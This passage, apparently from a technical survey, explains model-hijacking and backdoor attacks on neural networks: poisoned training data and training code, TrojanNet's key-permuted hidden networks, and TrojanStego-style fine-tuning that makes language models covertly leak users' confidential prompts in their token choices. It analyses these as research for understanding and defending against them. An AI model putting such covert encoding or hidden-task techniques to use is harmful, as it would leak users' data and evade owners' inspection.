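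For example, forty people could be numbered 0 to 39 and divided into four groups of ten. If the attacker submits a camouflaged picture of person 27's face, the model should answer "bird", which is label 2 and stands for the group from 20 to 29. The attacker then adds that group's coloured square to the same picture and submits it again. This time the model should answer "horse", which is label 7, because 27 divided by 10 leaves a remainder of 7. Without the square, an ordinary classifier would give the picture the same label both times.

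Accuracy on the original task barely changed, but the attack success rate fell below 30%. Salem and colleagues attribute the drop to having more classes than labels. However, they tested the method on ten digits in the ten-class photo sorter, where the one-step attack had reached 99%. The hidden task had no more classes than the model had labels, so the drop must have come from the two-step method itself. Both steps have to be right, but two steps that were each right 99% of the time would still succeed 98% of the time. For the attack to succeed less than 30% of the time, at least one step must have been right less than 55% of the time. This may be because the network had to learn different labels for pictures that differed only by a small square.

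### CAMH and the raw scores

He and colleagues get past the limit by reading more than the label. Before a classifier picks a label, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each one. Even after rounding, ten scores contain far more information than the name of the largest. If a service returned ten probabilities to two decimal places, there would be more than four trillion possible answers, or about 42 bits. (No attack has to use all of that, and a network might not learn to.)

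Their attack, CAMH, short for Category-Agnostic Model Hijacking, places a small extra layer after the network's last one. They call it the Synchronized Optimization Layer. In symbols,

$$y = f_\theta(x) \in \mathbb{R}^{C_1}, \qquad z = h_{\hat\theta}(y) \in \mathbb{R}^{C_2}$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network that the owner will use, $y$ is its list of $C_1$ raw scores, $h_{\hat\theta}$ is the extra layer with its own weights $\hat\theta$, and $z$ is a list of $C_2$ scores, one for each hidden class. Each new score is a weighted sum of the old ones, so going from ten labels to a hundred hidden classes takes about a thousand weights. The attacker never releases this layer. The owner receives $f_\theta$, which looks like a complete, ordinary classifier, and the attacker runs $h_{\hat\theta}$ privately on the scores that the service returns. The layer does the job of the label mapping, with arithmetic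 in place of a table.

Ten scores can separate a hundred classes, and in principle even two could. Two scores define a point on a plane, and the hundred classes can be placed at a hundred points around a circle. A straight line can then separate each point from all the others, and a layer of weighted sums can make these straight cuts. With only two scores, however, neighbouring classes would be so close together that small errors in the scores would cause wrong answers, while ten scores leave much more room between classes.

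The second component of CAMH is a noise pattern $\delta$, which the attacker adds to every hidden-task picture, both in training and at each query. Unlike the Camouflager's disguise, it isn't meant to fool people. Its purpose is to bring those pictures closer to the kind of data that the network handles in its original task. He and colleagues choose it by

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \big[\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_M, f_\theta) + \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_H \oplus \delta,\; h_{\hat\theta} \circ f_\theta)\big]$$

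Here $\mathcal{D}_M$ is the original task's data, $\mathcal{D}_H \oplus \delta$ is the hidden task's data with the noise added, and $h_{\hat\theta} \circ f_\theta$ is the network followed by the extra layer. The first term doesn't contain $\delta$, so it can't influence the choice, and He and colleagues leave it out of the algorithm in their appendix.

Two nested loops then balance the tasks. In each pass, the outer loop adjusts the network on the original task. The inner loop adjusts the extra layer on the noisy hidden-task pictures, then the noise pattern. According to the main text, the inner loop also adjusts the network's own weights, but the paper's algorithm changes only the extra layer's weights at that step. If the algorithm were right, the hidden data would never affect the network, and the attacker would just be interpreting a clean model's scores. One experiment suggests that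 the main text is right. With neither the noise nor the extra layer, a classifier for handwritten digits still reached 92% of a clean network's accuracy on photographed house numbers, which it could hardly have done without training on them.

CAMH's attacker needs control of training, the original task's data, and the deployed model's raw scores. If the model returned only the winning label, the extra layer would be useless and the 3.3-bit limit would apply again.

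The exploitability ratio of He and colleagues is the hijacked model's accuracy on the hidden task divided by a clean model's. The table shows the hijacked model's actual accuracy for a ResNet18, calculated by multiplying the ratio by the clean accuracies in their appendix. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs, and SVHN contains the house numbers.

| Original task | Hidden task | Exploitability ratio | Accuracy on the hidden task |
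|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 65% | 40% |
| MNIST, 10 classes | GTSRB, 43 classes | 64% | 59% |
| SVHN, 10 classes | GTSRB, 43 classes | 85% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 91% | 81% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that the attack exceeds the limit. A single label would allow at most 10% accuracy on a hundred equally common classes, and CAMH reached 40% while lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy by about two points. That is still poor compared with a clean ResNet18, which gets 62% on CIFAR-100. Using a larger network, ResNet34, raised the hidden task's accuracy to 43%. Ghorbel and colleagues, who also use scores but don't modify the model, can also distinguish more classes than the original task has.

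The contribution of each component is less clear. He and colleagues tested them separately only with house numbers hidden in the handwritten-digit classifier, where both tasks have ten classes and the extra layer isn't needed. Using both components raised the exploitability ratio from 92.2% to 94.7% on ResNet18 and from 88.4% to 93.3% on ResNet34. Using the layer alone made the ResNet18 result very slightly worse.

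They also compared CAMH with their own reconstructions of the two Chameleon attacks. On the same pair of tasks, the reconstructions scored below 10%, no better than guessing, while CAMH scored over 94%. This is weak evidence of which method is better designed, because CAMH's attacker runs the training, while the Chameleon attacker only contributes pictures.

### Hiding a class in a translation

A translation or summarisation model has no fixed list of labels, and there is usually more than one correct output. For example, "The film is dull" and "This film is dull" are both acceptable translations of the same German sentence. Si, Backes and colleagues (2023), in *Two-in-One*, use this freedom to hide a classification task in a text generator. Their attack, Ditto, leaves the input unchanged and encodes the answer in the wording of the output.

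The code consists of stopwords, which are very common words such as "the", "but" and "was". The German list that they used has 232. To hide a task with two classes, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the attacker splits the list at random into two sets of 116, one for each class. The attack on an English-to-German translator then goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes film reviews whose class they know and gets a plain translation of each from a public service, Google Translate in the experiments.
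2. A masked language model, which is a network that fills in blanks in a sentence, goes through the translation word by word and proposes replacements and insertions.
3. The attacker scores every candidate sentence, keeps the best and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The attacker puts the reviews, paired with their altered translations, where the owner will collect them as training data.

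The score is a sum of two parts:

$$S = S_{sem} + S_{hij}, \qquad S_{hij} = \frac{\text{count}(y, H_l)}{|y|}$$

$S_{sem}$ measures how close the candidate $y$ is in meaning to the plain translation, which keeps the disguise plausible. $S_{hij}$ is the share of words in $y$ that belong to $H_l$, the stopword set for the review's class $l$, and it strengthens the hidden signal. The Camouflager's losses serve the same two purposes.

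For readability, this invented example uses a German-to-English translator. Suppose the set for unfavourable reviews includes "this", "was" and "its", and the set for favourable reviews includes "the", "is" and "and". The attacker's review is "Der Film ist langweilig, und das Ende ist schlecht", and its plain translation is "The film is boring and the ending is bad." All five stopwords in the translation belong to the favourable set, so $S_{hij}$ for the unfavourable class is zero. After a few replacements, the sentence becomes "This film was boring and its ending was bad." Four of its nine words are in the unfavourable set, so the score is 0.44. The tense is wrong, but the English is fluent and the meaning has hardly changed.

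Training on thousands of such pairs teaches the translator to prefer one set of stopwords for unfavourable reviews and the other for favourable ones. To use it, the attacker sends in a new review exactly as it stands and adds up the stopwords from each set in the output. Each word $w$ has a weight,

$$F_w = 1 - \frac{\text{count}(w)}{|D_{stopword}|}$$

where $\text{count}(w)$ is how often the word appears in the plain translations and $|D_{stopword}|$ is the total number of stopwords there. If "and" makes up 8% of all stopwords, "was" 5%, "this" 2% and "its" 1%, their weights are 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. An output with the same wording as the example would score $0.98 + 0.95 + 0.99 + 0.95 = 3.87$ for unfavourable and 0.92 for favourable, so the attacker would read "unfavourable". The weights are meant to make rare words count for more, but they are all so close to one that the method is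 nearly a plain count.

#### Success and text quality

Si and colleagues hijacked a translation model, a summarisation model and a language model that continues text. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained only on the hidden task.

| Original task | Hidden task | Classes | Attack success rate | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 84.6% | 94.4% |
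| Translation | Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| Translation | Topic of news articles | 4 | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| Translation | Whether a sentence answers a question | 2 | 82.3% | 92.0% |
| Summarising | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Summarising | Sentiment of long film reviews | 2 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Continuing a text | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 67.5% | 94.4% |

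The news topics did best among the translation results although they have the most classes, probably because their inputs are longer. The news inputs average 38 words and the short film reviews nine, so a translated news item can hold many more stopwords, and a few wrong ones matter less. The text-continuing model did worst. Si and colleagues suggest that its output is so loosely constrained that it often strays from the coded words.

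Ordinary users of the translator would not have noticed the attack. Its BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, was 28.5 before the attack and between 28.2 and 29.0 after it. The summariser's scores were equally stable.

Hiding answers in text damages the text. In the main translation experiment, the attack changed 55% of the words in the poisoned translations. In one German example, a phrase meaning "the part where nothing happens" became something no German speaker would write. In a summary, "his future wife, who becomes his slave" became "his then wife, whom becomes an slave", and a character called Wang Lung became Wang Ma, presumably because "ma" is on the English stopword list. More rounds of rewriting strengthened the signal but damaged the text further. Between one round and ten, the success rate rose from 53%, barely better than a coin toss, to 88.8%,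 while the translator's BLEU score on film reviews fell from 41.9 to 14.9.

Even these scores may be too high, because the reference translations came from Google Translate, which also supplied the raw material for the poisoned training data. When the hidden task was sorting news, the hijacked translator scored 34.7 on news items and the clean one scored 18.4. Si and colleagues attribute the higher score to training on longer texts with unfamiliar words. Learning to imitate Google Translate may also have helped.

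They argue that owners would overlook the odd sentences because text from the internet is full of mistakes. That is plausible, since only about 1.4% of the 4.5 million sentence pairs in the training set were poisoned. (The paper gives 0.0139%, but its 63,450 poisoned pairs make up about 1.4% of the set.) This share is far smaller than in the image attacks, though the number of poisoned examples is larger. Halving the number of poisoned pairs cut the success rate to 75.8%, and with a tenth of them the model could barely perform the hidden task.

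Ditto doesn't alter the input, so undisguised inputs no longer have to get random answers. Anyone who has the hijacked translator translate a film review will get a coded translation, and anyone with the word sets can read the code. A second attacker with a conflicting code can also disrupt the attack. When two simulated attackers poisoned one translator with the same reviews but swapped the two word sets, the success rate fell to 49.3%.

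### Language models that carry messages

Ditto's code is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding both a message and its existence. Researchers have since built codes that carry much more information into the output of large language models, and some of these amount to a hidden task.

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a language model to leak the confidential text its users give it, rather than its training data. The attacker publishes the model as a tool for a task such as summarising documents. A company runs it on internal papers and publishes the results, and the attacker reads the secret from the published text without querying the model.

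The code works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Each token has an ID number, and in the main version an even number stands for 0 and an odd number for 1. Each secret was four lowercase letters, which take 32 bits in the standard computer encoding, so the first 32 tokens of a reply encode it. To build the training data, Meier and colleagues had two models of about eight billion weights write replies, restricting each token to an even or odd number as the secret required. After fine-tuning on about 405,000 of these replies, the models followed the code without the restriction.

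The better model, Llama 8B, reproduced a new secret perfectly 87% of the time when it had trained on the rest of the prompt, and 56% of the time when it hadn't. Quality suffered here too, with the model losing about 11% of its score on two general benchmarks. Human judges who knew what to look for correctly labeled 79% of outputs as coded or clean.

This is a hidden task by the definition used for image classifiers, because the attacker trained the model to do something alongside its advertised job without the user's knowledge, and the hidden output can be right or wrong. Unlike with the photo sorter, the victim supplies the input, and the model copies information instead of working out an answer such as which digit a picture shows. Meier and colleagues compare their method to a backdoor but point out that it operates during normal use, not only on rare inputs.

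An odd-or-even code is easy to guess, so *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) uses a secret key to assign tokens to groups. A defender who can inspect and query the model still can't read the message directly. The key serves the same purpose as the private label mapping. This is also a hidden task, because the attacker again fine-tunes the model to encode secrets from its prompts.

Other recent methods hide messages in generated text without giving the model a second task. In *Steganography Without Modification* (2026), the sender encodes a message in the seed, the starting number for a language model's random choices, and the receiver recovers the seed from the finished text. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) presents a method that generates an innocent-looking text from the secret message. In both, the sender uses the model as a writing tool, and the seed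 method leaves the weights unchanged. Neither method is model hijacking, because nobody has trained the model to do anything its owner doesn't know about.

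## Holding two tasks in one set of weights

The hijacked photo sorter applies the same weights in the same order for both tasks, whether it is labelling a photograph of a frog "frog" or a camouflaged 7 "horse". Training therefore has to find one set of weights that works for both, although sorting photographs and reading digits have little in common.

### Spare capacity

Such a set of weights usually exists because networks have many more weights than one task needs. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has about 25.6 million, or more than 500 for each of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. Researchers can delete most of a trained network's weights without much loss of accuracy. A network can even fit a training set with random labels, which it has to memorise because there is no pattern to learn. Pretrained networks also have a high steganographic capacity, a related property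 described in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025). This is the amount of hidden data that fits into a network's weights before accuracy drops by more than a set amount, which is 1% in that paper.

Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, used the spare capacity deliberately, by adding the weights of several networks together and storing only the sum. In the simplest version, each network has its own random list of plus and minus ones, called a context. If a unit has weights $w_1$ in one network and $w_2$ in another, with contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$, the stored weights are

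$$W = w_1 \odot c_1 + w_2 \odot c_2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying $W$ by $c_1$ gives back $w_1$, because each sign times itself is one, plus a remainder made of $w_2$ with random signs. When the unit adds up its many inputs, the terms in the remainder mostly cancel out.

Cheung and colleagues trained networks on fifty versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. At the end, an ordinary network averaged 61.8% on the last ten versions, while one with sign contexts averaged 97.6%. Larger networks forgot less, and with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, training on 49 further versions left accuracy on the first almost unchanged.

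The ordinary network did badly because it learned the versions one after another, and each new version overwrote earlier ones. A hijacker doesn't have this problem, because the owner's training algorithm draws photographs and disguised digits from the same collection throughout. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) observes that existing superposition methods require a context, a mask or some other selector to retrieve the right network. The hijacker doesn't need a context, because in the photo sorter the features that the Camouflager puts into a picture serve as the selector.

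### Where two tasks conflict

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the algorithm calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and then moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. When the loss is the sum of two tasks' losses, its gradient is the sum of the two tasks' gradients, so a single step lowers both losses when those gradients point in similar directions.

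The number of examples for each task in a poisoned training set determines how much that task counts, so an attacker who contributes data can adjust the balance between the tasks only by adding more or fewer examples.

Two tasks conflict outright if they require different answers to the same input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a planted task conflicts with the main task only on inputs that contain the trigger. If such inputs were common in ordinary use, no network could be accurate on both tasks, so the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs rarely contain. The photo sorter's camouflage meets this condition because the owner's test photographs contain no camouflaged digits.

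Tasks with no inputs in common can still interfere, because a change to a shared weight may help one and harm the other. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, studied this in networks that analyse street scenes. Interference stayed about the same when they replaced a ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18. But after they added a third task and raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19, training on a plain sum of the losses did clearly worse than a method that balances the tasks. They attribute this to greater competition for the shared weights. That fits the earlier hijacking results, in which the photo sorter lost half a point of accuracy with hidden digits and nearly four points with hidden portraits.

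### Poisoning the training code

An attacker who contributes data relies on the owner's training to resolve these conflicts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker can manage them directly, because the altered code returns a weighted sum of two losses. In the version presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021, the code copies the owner's batch, then uses one function to add the trigger to each input and another to work out the label that the attacker wants. It then computes a separate gradient for each loss and uses the two gradients to set the coefficients of the sum.

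The code can compute gradients but can't apply them to the network, because a separate component, the optimizer, changes the weights. The attacker can therefore influence the network only through the loss that the code returns.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each layer using running averages collected during training. A batch whose inputs all had the same label could distort those averages, so the code checks whether the network uses batch normalisation and, if it does, alters only some of the inputs.

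The extra work also slows training, since each attacked batch needs one more forward pass and two more backward passes to find the coefficients. To save time, the code can start the attack only once the loss has nearly stopped falling, or attack only some of the batches. In one test on a film-review classifier, the code attacked a tenth of the batches and replaced half the inputs in each. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack.

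### Balancing two gradients

To set the coefficients, the code uses the multiple gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to large neural networks. Let $g$ be the gradient of the original task's loss and $g^*$ the gradient of the attacker's. The algorithm finds the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

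$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1} \left\| \alpha_0\, g + \alpha_1\, g^* \right\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1,\;\; \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0$$

If both gradients are drawn as arrows from the same point, the possible combinations lie on the straight line between their tips, and the algorithm picks the place on that line nearest to the starting point. For two tasks there is a direct formula,

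$$\alpha_0 = \frac{(g^* - g)\cdot g^*}{\|g - g^*\|_2^2}$$

with any result below 0 set to 0 and any result above 1 set to 1.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradient is $(5, 0)$ for the original task and $(-2, 1)$ for the attacker's. Lowering the first weight helps the original task and harms the attacker's. The numerator is $(-7, 1)\cdot(-2, 1) = 15$ and the denominator is $49 + 1 = 50$, so $\alpha_0$ is 0.3 and $\alpha_1$ is 0.7. The table compares this choice with equal coefficients, for a step of size 0.01. Each loss changes by approximately minus the step size times the dot product of its own gradient and the combined one.

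| Coefficients | Combined gradient | Change in original loss | Change in attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.075 | +0.025 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.005 | −0.005 |

When the coefficients are equal, the longer gradient dominates and the attacker's task gets worse. The algorithm instead chooses coefficients that make both losses fall by the same amount. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) describes the method as a search for the step that maximises the smallest improvement across the tasks.

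If the attacker's gradient were $(2, 1)$ instead, the two gradients would have the same sign for the first weight. The formula would give $-0.5$, which becomes 0, so the combined gradient would be the attacker's alone. A step along $(2, 1)$ would still lower the original task's loss by 0.1, and the attacker's by 0.05. If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the combined gradient would be zero. No small step could then improve both tasks, and the algorithm would stop rather than improve one at the other's expense.

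Because of this caution, the balanced step in the example lowers the original loss only one fifteenth as much as the equal-coefficient step does. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the algorithm often learns much more slowly than other methods. Later work also showed that the algorithm can fail to converge when the gradients come from random batches, as they do in the attack.

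#### Whether the attacker needs it

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the balancing on a network that reads two-digit numbers. They planted two extra tasks, each with its own trigger. One trigger makes the network add the digits, so 73 becomes 10, and the other makes it multiply them, so 73 becomes 21.

| Coefficients | Reading the number | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
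| Fixed, equal for all three tasks | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| Set by the algorithm | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

In the text, they report that reading accuracy rose by 3% or more, but these figures differ by 1.6 points. The algorithm also did better than poisoning any fixed fraction of each batch.

Researchers disagree about whether such methods are worthwhile in general. Sener and Koltun argue that a weighted sum of losses only makes sense when the tasks don't compete, which they consider rare. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found no improvement over ordinary training on a weighted average in large experiments on language and vision tasks. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that a plain sum, combined with standard precautions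 against overfitting, matched or beat the specialised methods, including this algorithm. Gama and Grassi found that balancing helped on harder mixtures of tasks, although well-chosen fixed coefficients could be competitive.

This attacker can't train several times and compare the results, which is how one would choose good fixed coefficients. That is a better argument for automatic balancing than the claim that no fixed coefficients would work. But equal coefficients, which need no tuning, brought all three number tasks above 93%. An attacker without the balancing algorithm would have lost about two points at most in that experiment.

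### Counting faces and naming people

The most worrying demonstration in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's paper is a network that counts the people in a photograph. An owner might use such a network to measure pedestrian traffic or room occupancy without identifying anyone. When a particular pixel is switched off, the hijacked network instead reports which of four chosen people is present.

The photographs came from PIPA, a research collection with tags identifying the people in each picture. The training set had 22,424 photographs and the test set had 2,444, together showing 2,356 people. The original task had five labels: one, two, three, four, and five or more. The attacker's task had to use the same five outputs, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov picked four people at random from those with more than 90 photographs each, gave each person one output, and used the fifth for "none of them". The attacker's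 code must identify who is in a training photograph, either from the picture's tags or by running its own face classifier.

Fewer than one training photograph in fifty showed any of the four faces, so a network could have reached a very low loss by always predicting "none". To prevent this, the code divided each example's loss by the number of examples in the batch that shared its attacker's label, which gave more weight to each photograph of a rare face.

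The hijacked network counted faces correctly in 86.9% of photographs, compared with 87.3% before the attack. With the pixel off, it identified people with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for the clean network and 20% for guessing among five answers. The 62% can't be accuracy on the natural mixture of photographs, because a network that always answered "none" would score about 98% there.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report how often the network misidentifies a stranger as one of the four people, which matters as much for surveillance as the 62%. Suppose that 18 of 1,000 photographs show a target, roughly the proportion in the training set, and that the network wrongly identifies someone as a target in 10% of the others. It would correctly identify about 11 targets and raise about 98 false alarms. The task also covered only four people, each with dozens of training photographs.

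An attacker who wanted to use the network would have to get that pixel switched off in the photographs it processes and would then need to read the count. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the count might be public, for instance on a dashboard of attendance figures. (They class this network as a backdoored model, using a definition broad enough to include a whole second task.)

### TrojanNet

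In the face counter and the photo sorter, the input determines which task the network performs. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) presents TrojanNet, which switches tasks by rearranging the weights instead. It trains one set of weights to work as one network in the published order and as a different network in a secret order.

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights, here 2, −1, 0 and 3. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In the published network, the outputs stand for "cat" and "dog". The secret network takes the same weights in the order third, first, fourth, second, which gives 0, 2, 3 and −1, and its outputs stand for two people, "Ann" and "Ben". Both networks receive the input (1, 2).

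| Order of the weights | Weights for first output | Weights for second output | Outputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2, −1 | 0, 3 | 0 and 6 | Dog |
| Secret | 0, 2 | 3, −1 | 4 and 1 | Ann |

Four weights have only 24 possible orders. One layer of ResNet50 with 36,864 weights has about $10^{152{,}336}$.

The secret order can be regenerated from a key as short as a password, so nobody has to store it. The key seeds a generator that always produces the same random-looking permutation from the same key, and even a slight change to the key gives an unrelated permutation. A fixed rule derives a new key for every layer, so each layer gets its own permutation. *Unified Steganography via Implicit Neural Representation* (2025) similarly uses a private key to select which of a network's weights form the hidden content.

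To train the two networks together, Guo and colleagues minimise the sum of their average losses:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L_{\text{public}}\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{1}{B'}\sum_{i=1}^{B'} L_{\text{secret}}\big(h_\pi(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Here $h$ is the published network, $h_\pi$ is the same network after the permutation $\pi$, and the two sums run over a batch of $B$ public examples and a batch of $B'$ secret ones. Each weight has one position in each network, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those two positions. In the example, the weight 2 comes first in the published order and second in the secret one. If the gradient of the public loss is 0.3 at the first position and the gradient of the secret loss is −0.1 at the second, the training algorithm updates that weight using their sum, 0.2.

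Guo and colleagues trained ResNet50 on four standard datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). In the most demanding test, they used one set of weights for all four tasks, with a different permutation for each. They ran this test with both batch normalisation and group normalisation, which doesn't store running averages.

| Task | Alone, batch norm. | Four tasks, batch norm. | Alone, group norm. | Four tasks, group norm. |
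|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% | 93.35% | 90.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 74.89% | 68.22% | 65.81% |
| SVHN | 97.94% | 97.73% | 97.87% | 96.75% |
| GTSRB | 97.61% | 97.52% | 97.83% | 97.11% |

With batch normalisation, training four tasks in one set of weights lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by less on the other tasks. With only two tasks, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed between 94.00% and 94.36%. Guo and colleagues also trained ten permuted networks on the same task, which lowered accuracy by 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet18 lost more accuracy, as expected from the capacity argument.

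These losses are much smaller than those in most of the hijacking experiments. The published and secret networks share weights but use them in different computations, so they never have to give two different answers to one input. But the secret task has to fit the published network's outputs, so the four-task network would need at least a hundred outputs. An inspector might wonder why a network published for ten kinds of object had so many.

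### How hard a hidden network is to find

Guo and colleagues imagine an industrial spy who publishes an innocent-looking network with a company's proprietary model inside it. An inspector has the network's weights, knows how TrojanNet works and even knows what the secret task is, but lacks the key. The inspector's problem is then as follows: given a network $h$, labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$ of the secret task, a loss $\ell$ and a threshold $T$, is there a permutation $\pi$ for which

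$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\pi(x_i), y_i\big) < T\,?$$

They prove that this problem is NP-complete for two common losses for predicting quantities and two for classification. A problem is NP-complete if anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, and if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

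The proof for predicted quantities turns a known NP-complete puzzle into a search for a permutation. The puzzle lists groups of three statements and asks for a choice of true and false that makes exactly one statement in each group true. Guo and colleagues take a very simple network, a single weighted sum, whose weights are all 1 or −1. A permutation decides which variables in the puzzle get 1, for true, and which get −1, for false. Each group becomes an example with the correct output −1, which is what one 1 and two −1s add up to. A permutation that fits every example therefore solves the puzzle. (They repeat this for every possible number of 1s, because a permutation can't change how many there are.)

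The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that detecting a hidden network is computationally infeasible, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. Unless all NP-complete problems have fast methods, no fast method works on every network and every set of examples. But many NP-complete problems are easy in typical cases. The hard cases in the proof are single weighted sums with specially constructed examples, and a trained ResNet50 might be easier or harder to search.

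The theorem also covers every possible permutation, whereas a real hidden network uses one generated from a key. If the key is a memorable password, an inspector could try common passwords, rearranging the weights with each and testing the result on the secret task. A long random key would prevent this.

An inspector may be able to detect hidden tasks without finding the permutation. Batch normalisation stores running averages that suit one order of the weights, so a TrojanNet that uses it needs a separate set of averages for each key. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who finds the extra sets can infer that the file contains hidden tasks. Their main results, including the 93.83% on CIFAR-10, come from this easily recognised version. Group normalisation doesn't need the extra sets, but CIFAR-10 accuracy is then 90.04% with four tasks. With two tasks, accuracy drops much less and stays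 above 92%.

Finding a permutation that works wouldn't prove that a network hides a second task either. Guo and colleagues took a network trained only on CIFAR-100 and rearranged its weights to match, as closely as possible, those of another network trained on CIFAR-10. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, though nobody had hidden that task in it. A permutation of millions of weights can itself carry enough information to build a second network from almost any large set of numbers. An inspector who treated 90% accuracy as proof of a hidden task would therefore accuse innocent publishers.

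TrojanNet's main limitation for model hijacking is that the key holder needs a copy of the weights to rearrange them, which a service that only accepts inputs and returns answers doesn't provide. The key holder then runs the secret network on their own computer, which rules out parasitic computing. The accountability problem remains, because a model host could distribute a face recogniser inside a file that it believes contains a traffic-sign classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that switching tasks this way in a running model would require the attacker's code to run alongside the model and change its weights, which they call an exceptionally strong assumption.

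### Dormant Neural Trojans

*Dormant Neural Trojans* (Fu, Kiourti and Li, 2022) makes that assumption but needs to change far fewer weights. Its key is a small addition to the weights, $\delta$, that activates an ordinary backdoor rather than a hidden task. Without the key, the network gives the correct label even if the trigger is present. Adding the key makes it assign every picture with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, while it still labels ordinary pictures correctly. Training minimises the combined loss on ordinary and triggered pictures, with and without the key.

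The key can be as small as one changed weight, which was enough for MNIST. Five were enough for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 network scored 77.4% on clean pictures before the change and 76.8% after it, while an ordinarily trained network scored 78.7%. The change raised the share of triggered pictures that the network put in the attacker's class from 8.7%, about chance level, to 98.4%.

An attacker who can write to a deployed model's weights could replace the whole model file, but changing five numbers is much easier to do unnoticed. Fu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that altered a network's weights by flipping individual bits in a computer's memory.

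## Leaking training data as the hidden task

The hijacked photo sorter uses its spare capacity to read digits that the attacker sends in. That capacity can instead store copies of the owner's training pictures. The hidden task is then to return those pictures on request, which gives the attacker the owner's data.

The attack suits someone who can influence training on confidential data but can get only the finished model out of the protected environment, so the model has to carry the data. Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023), in *Transpose Attack*, describe medical platforms that let researchers train models on patients' scans and take home the models but not the scans. In federated learning, the coordinator can send doctored training code to the other members and get their models back. An attacker can also tamper with a company's training software and later buy a product that contains the model.

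### Deliberate and accidental memorisation

Ordinary networks memorise some of their training data without anyone intending it, but an attacker who relies on this can't choose which data is memorised. Amit and colleagues note that recovering complete examples from the weights has worked on very small networks trained on a few hundred examples, and is much harder on large ones. Language models do repeat passages from their training text, but Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* that finding those passages takes a great many queries, and that the attacker can't be sure whether an output is a real example or made up.

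In deliberate memorisation, the attacker selects examples, gives each one an address, and trains the network to reproduce each example from its address. Owners normally try to prevent a network from fitting its training examples too closely, but the attacker wants this close fit. The hidden task is easier in one respect than reading camouflaged digits, because a network that stores pictures only has to respond correctly to addresses used in training, while a digit reader has to identify digits that were not in its training set.

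### Secrets in the labels

The idea of training a model to leak its training data is older than model hijacking. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, considered a malicious supplier of training code. The customer runs the code on private data in a sealed environment, checks the model's accuracy, and then either publishes the weights or lets outsiders query the model.

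If the customer publishes the weights, the code can write data directly into them. Song and colleagues used a text classifier with 2.6 million weights, each stored as 32 bits. They overwrote the last 22 bits of every weight with compressed documents, which came to 57 million bits, or 70% of the training collection. Accuracy went from 80.58% to 80.60%. This is storage rather than a hidden task, because the network never computes anything with the documents.

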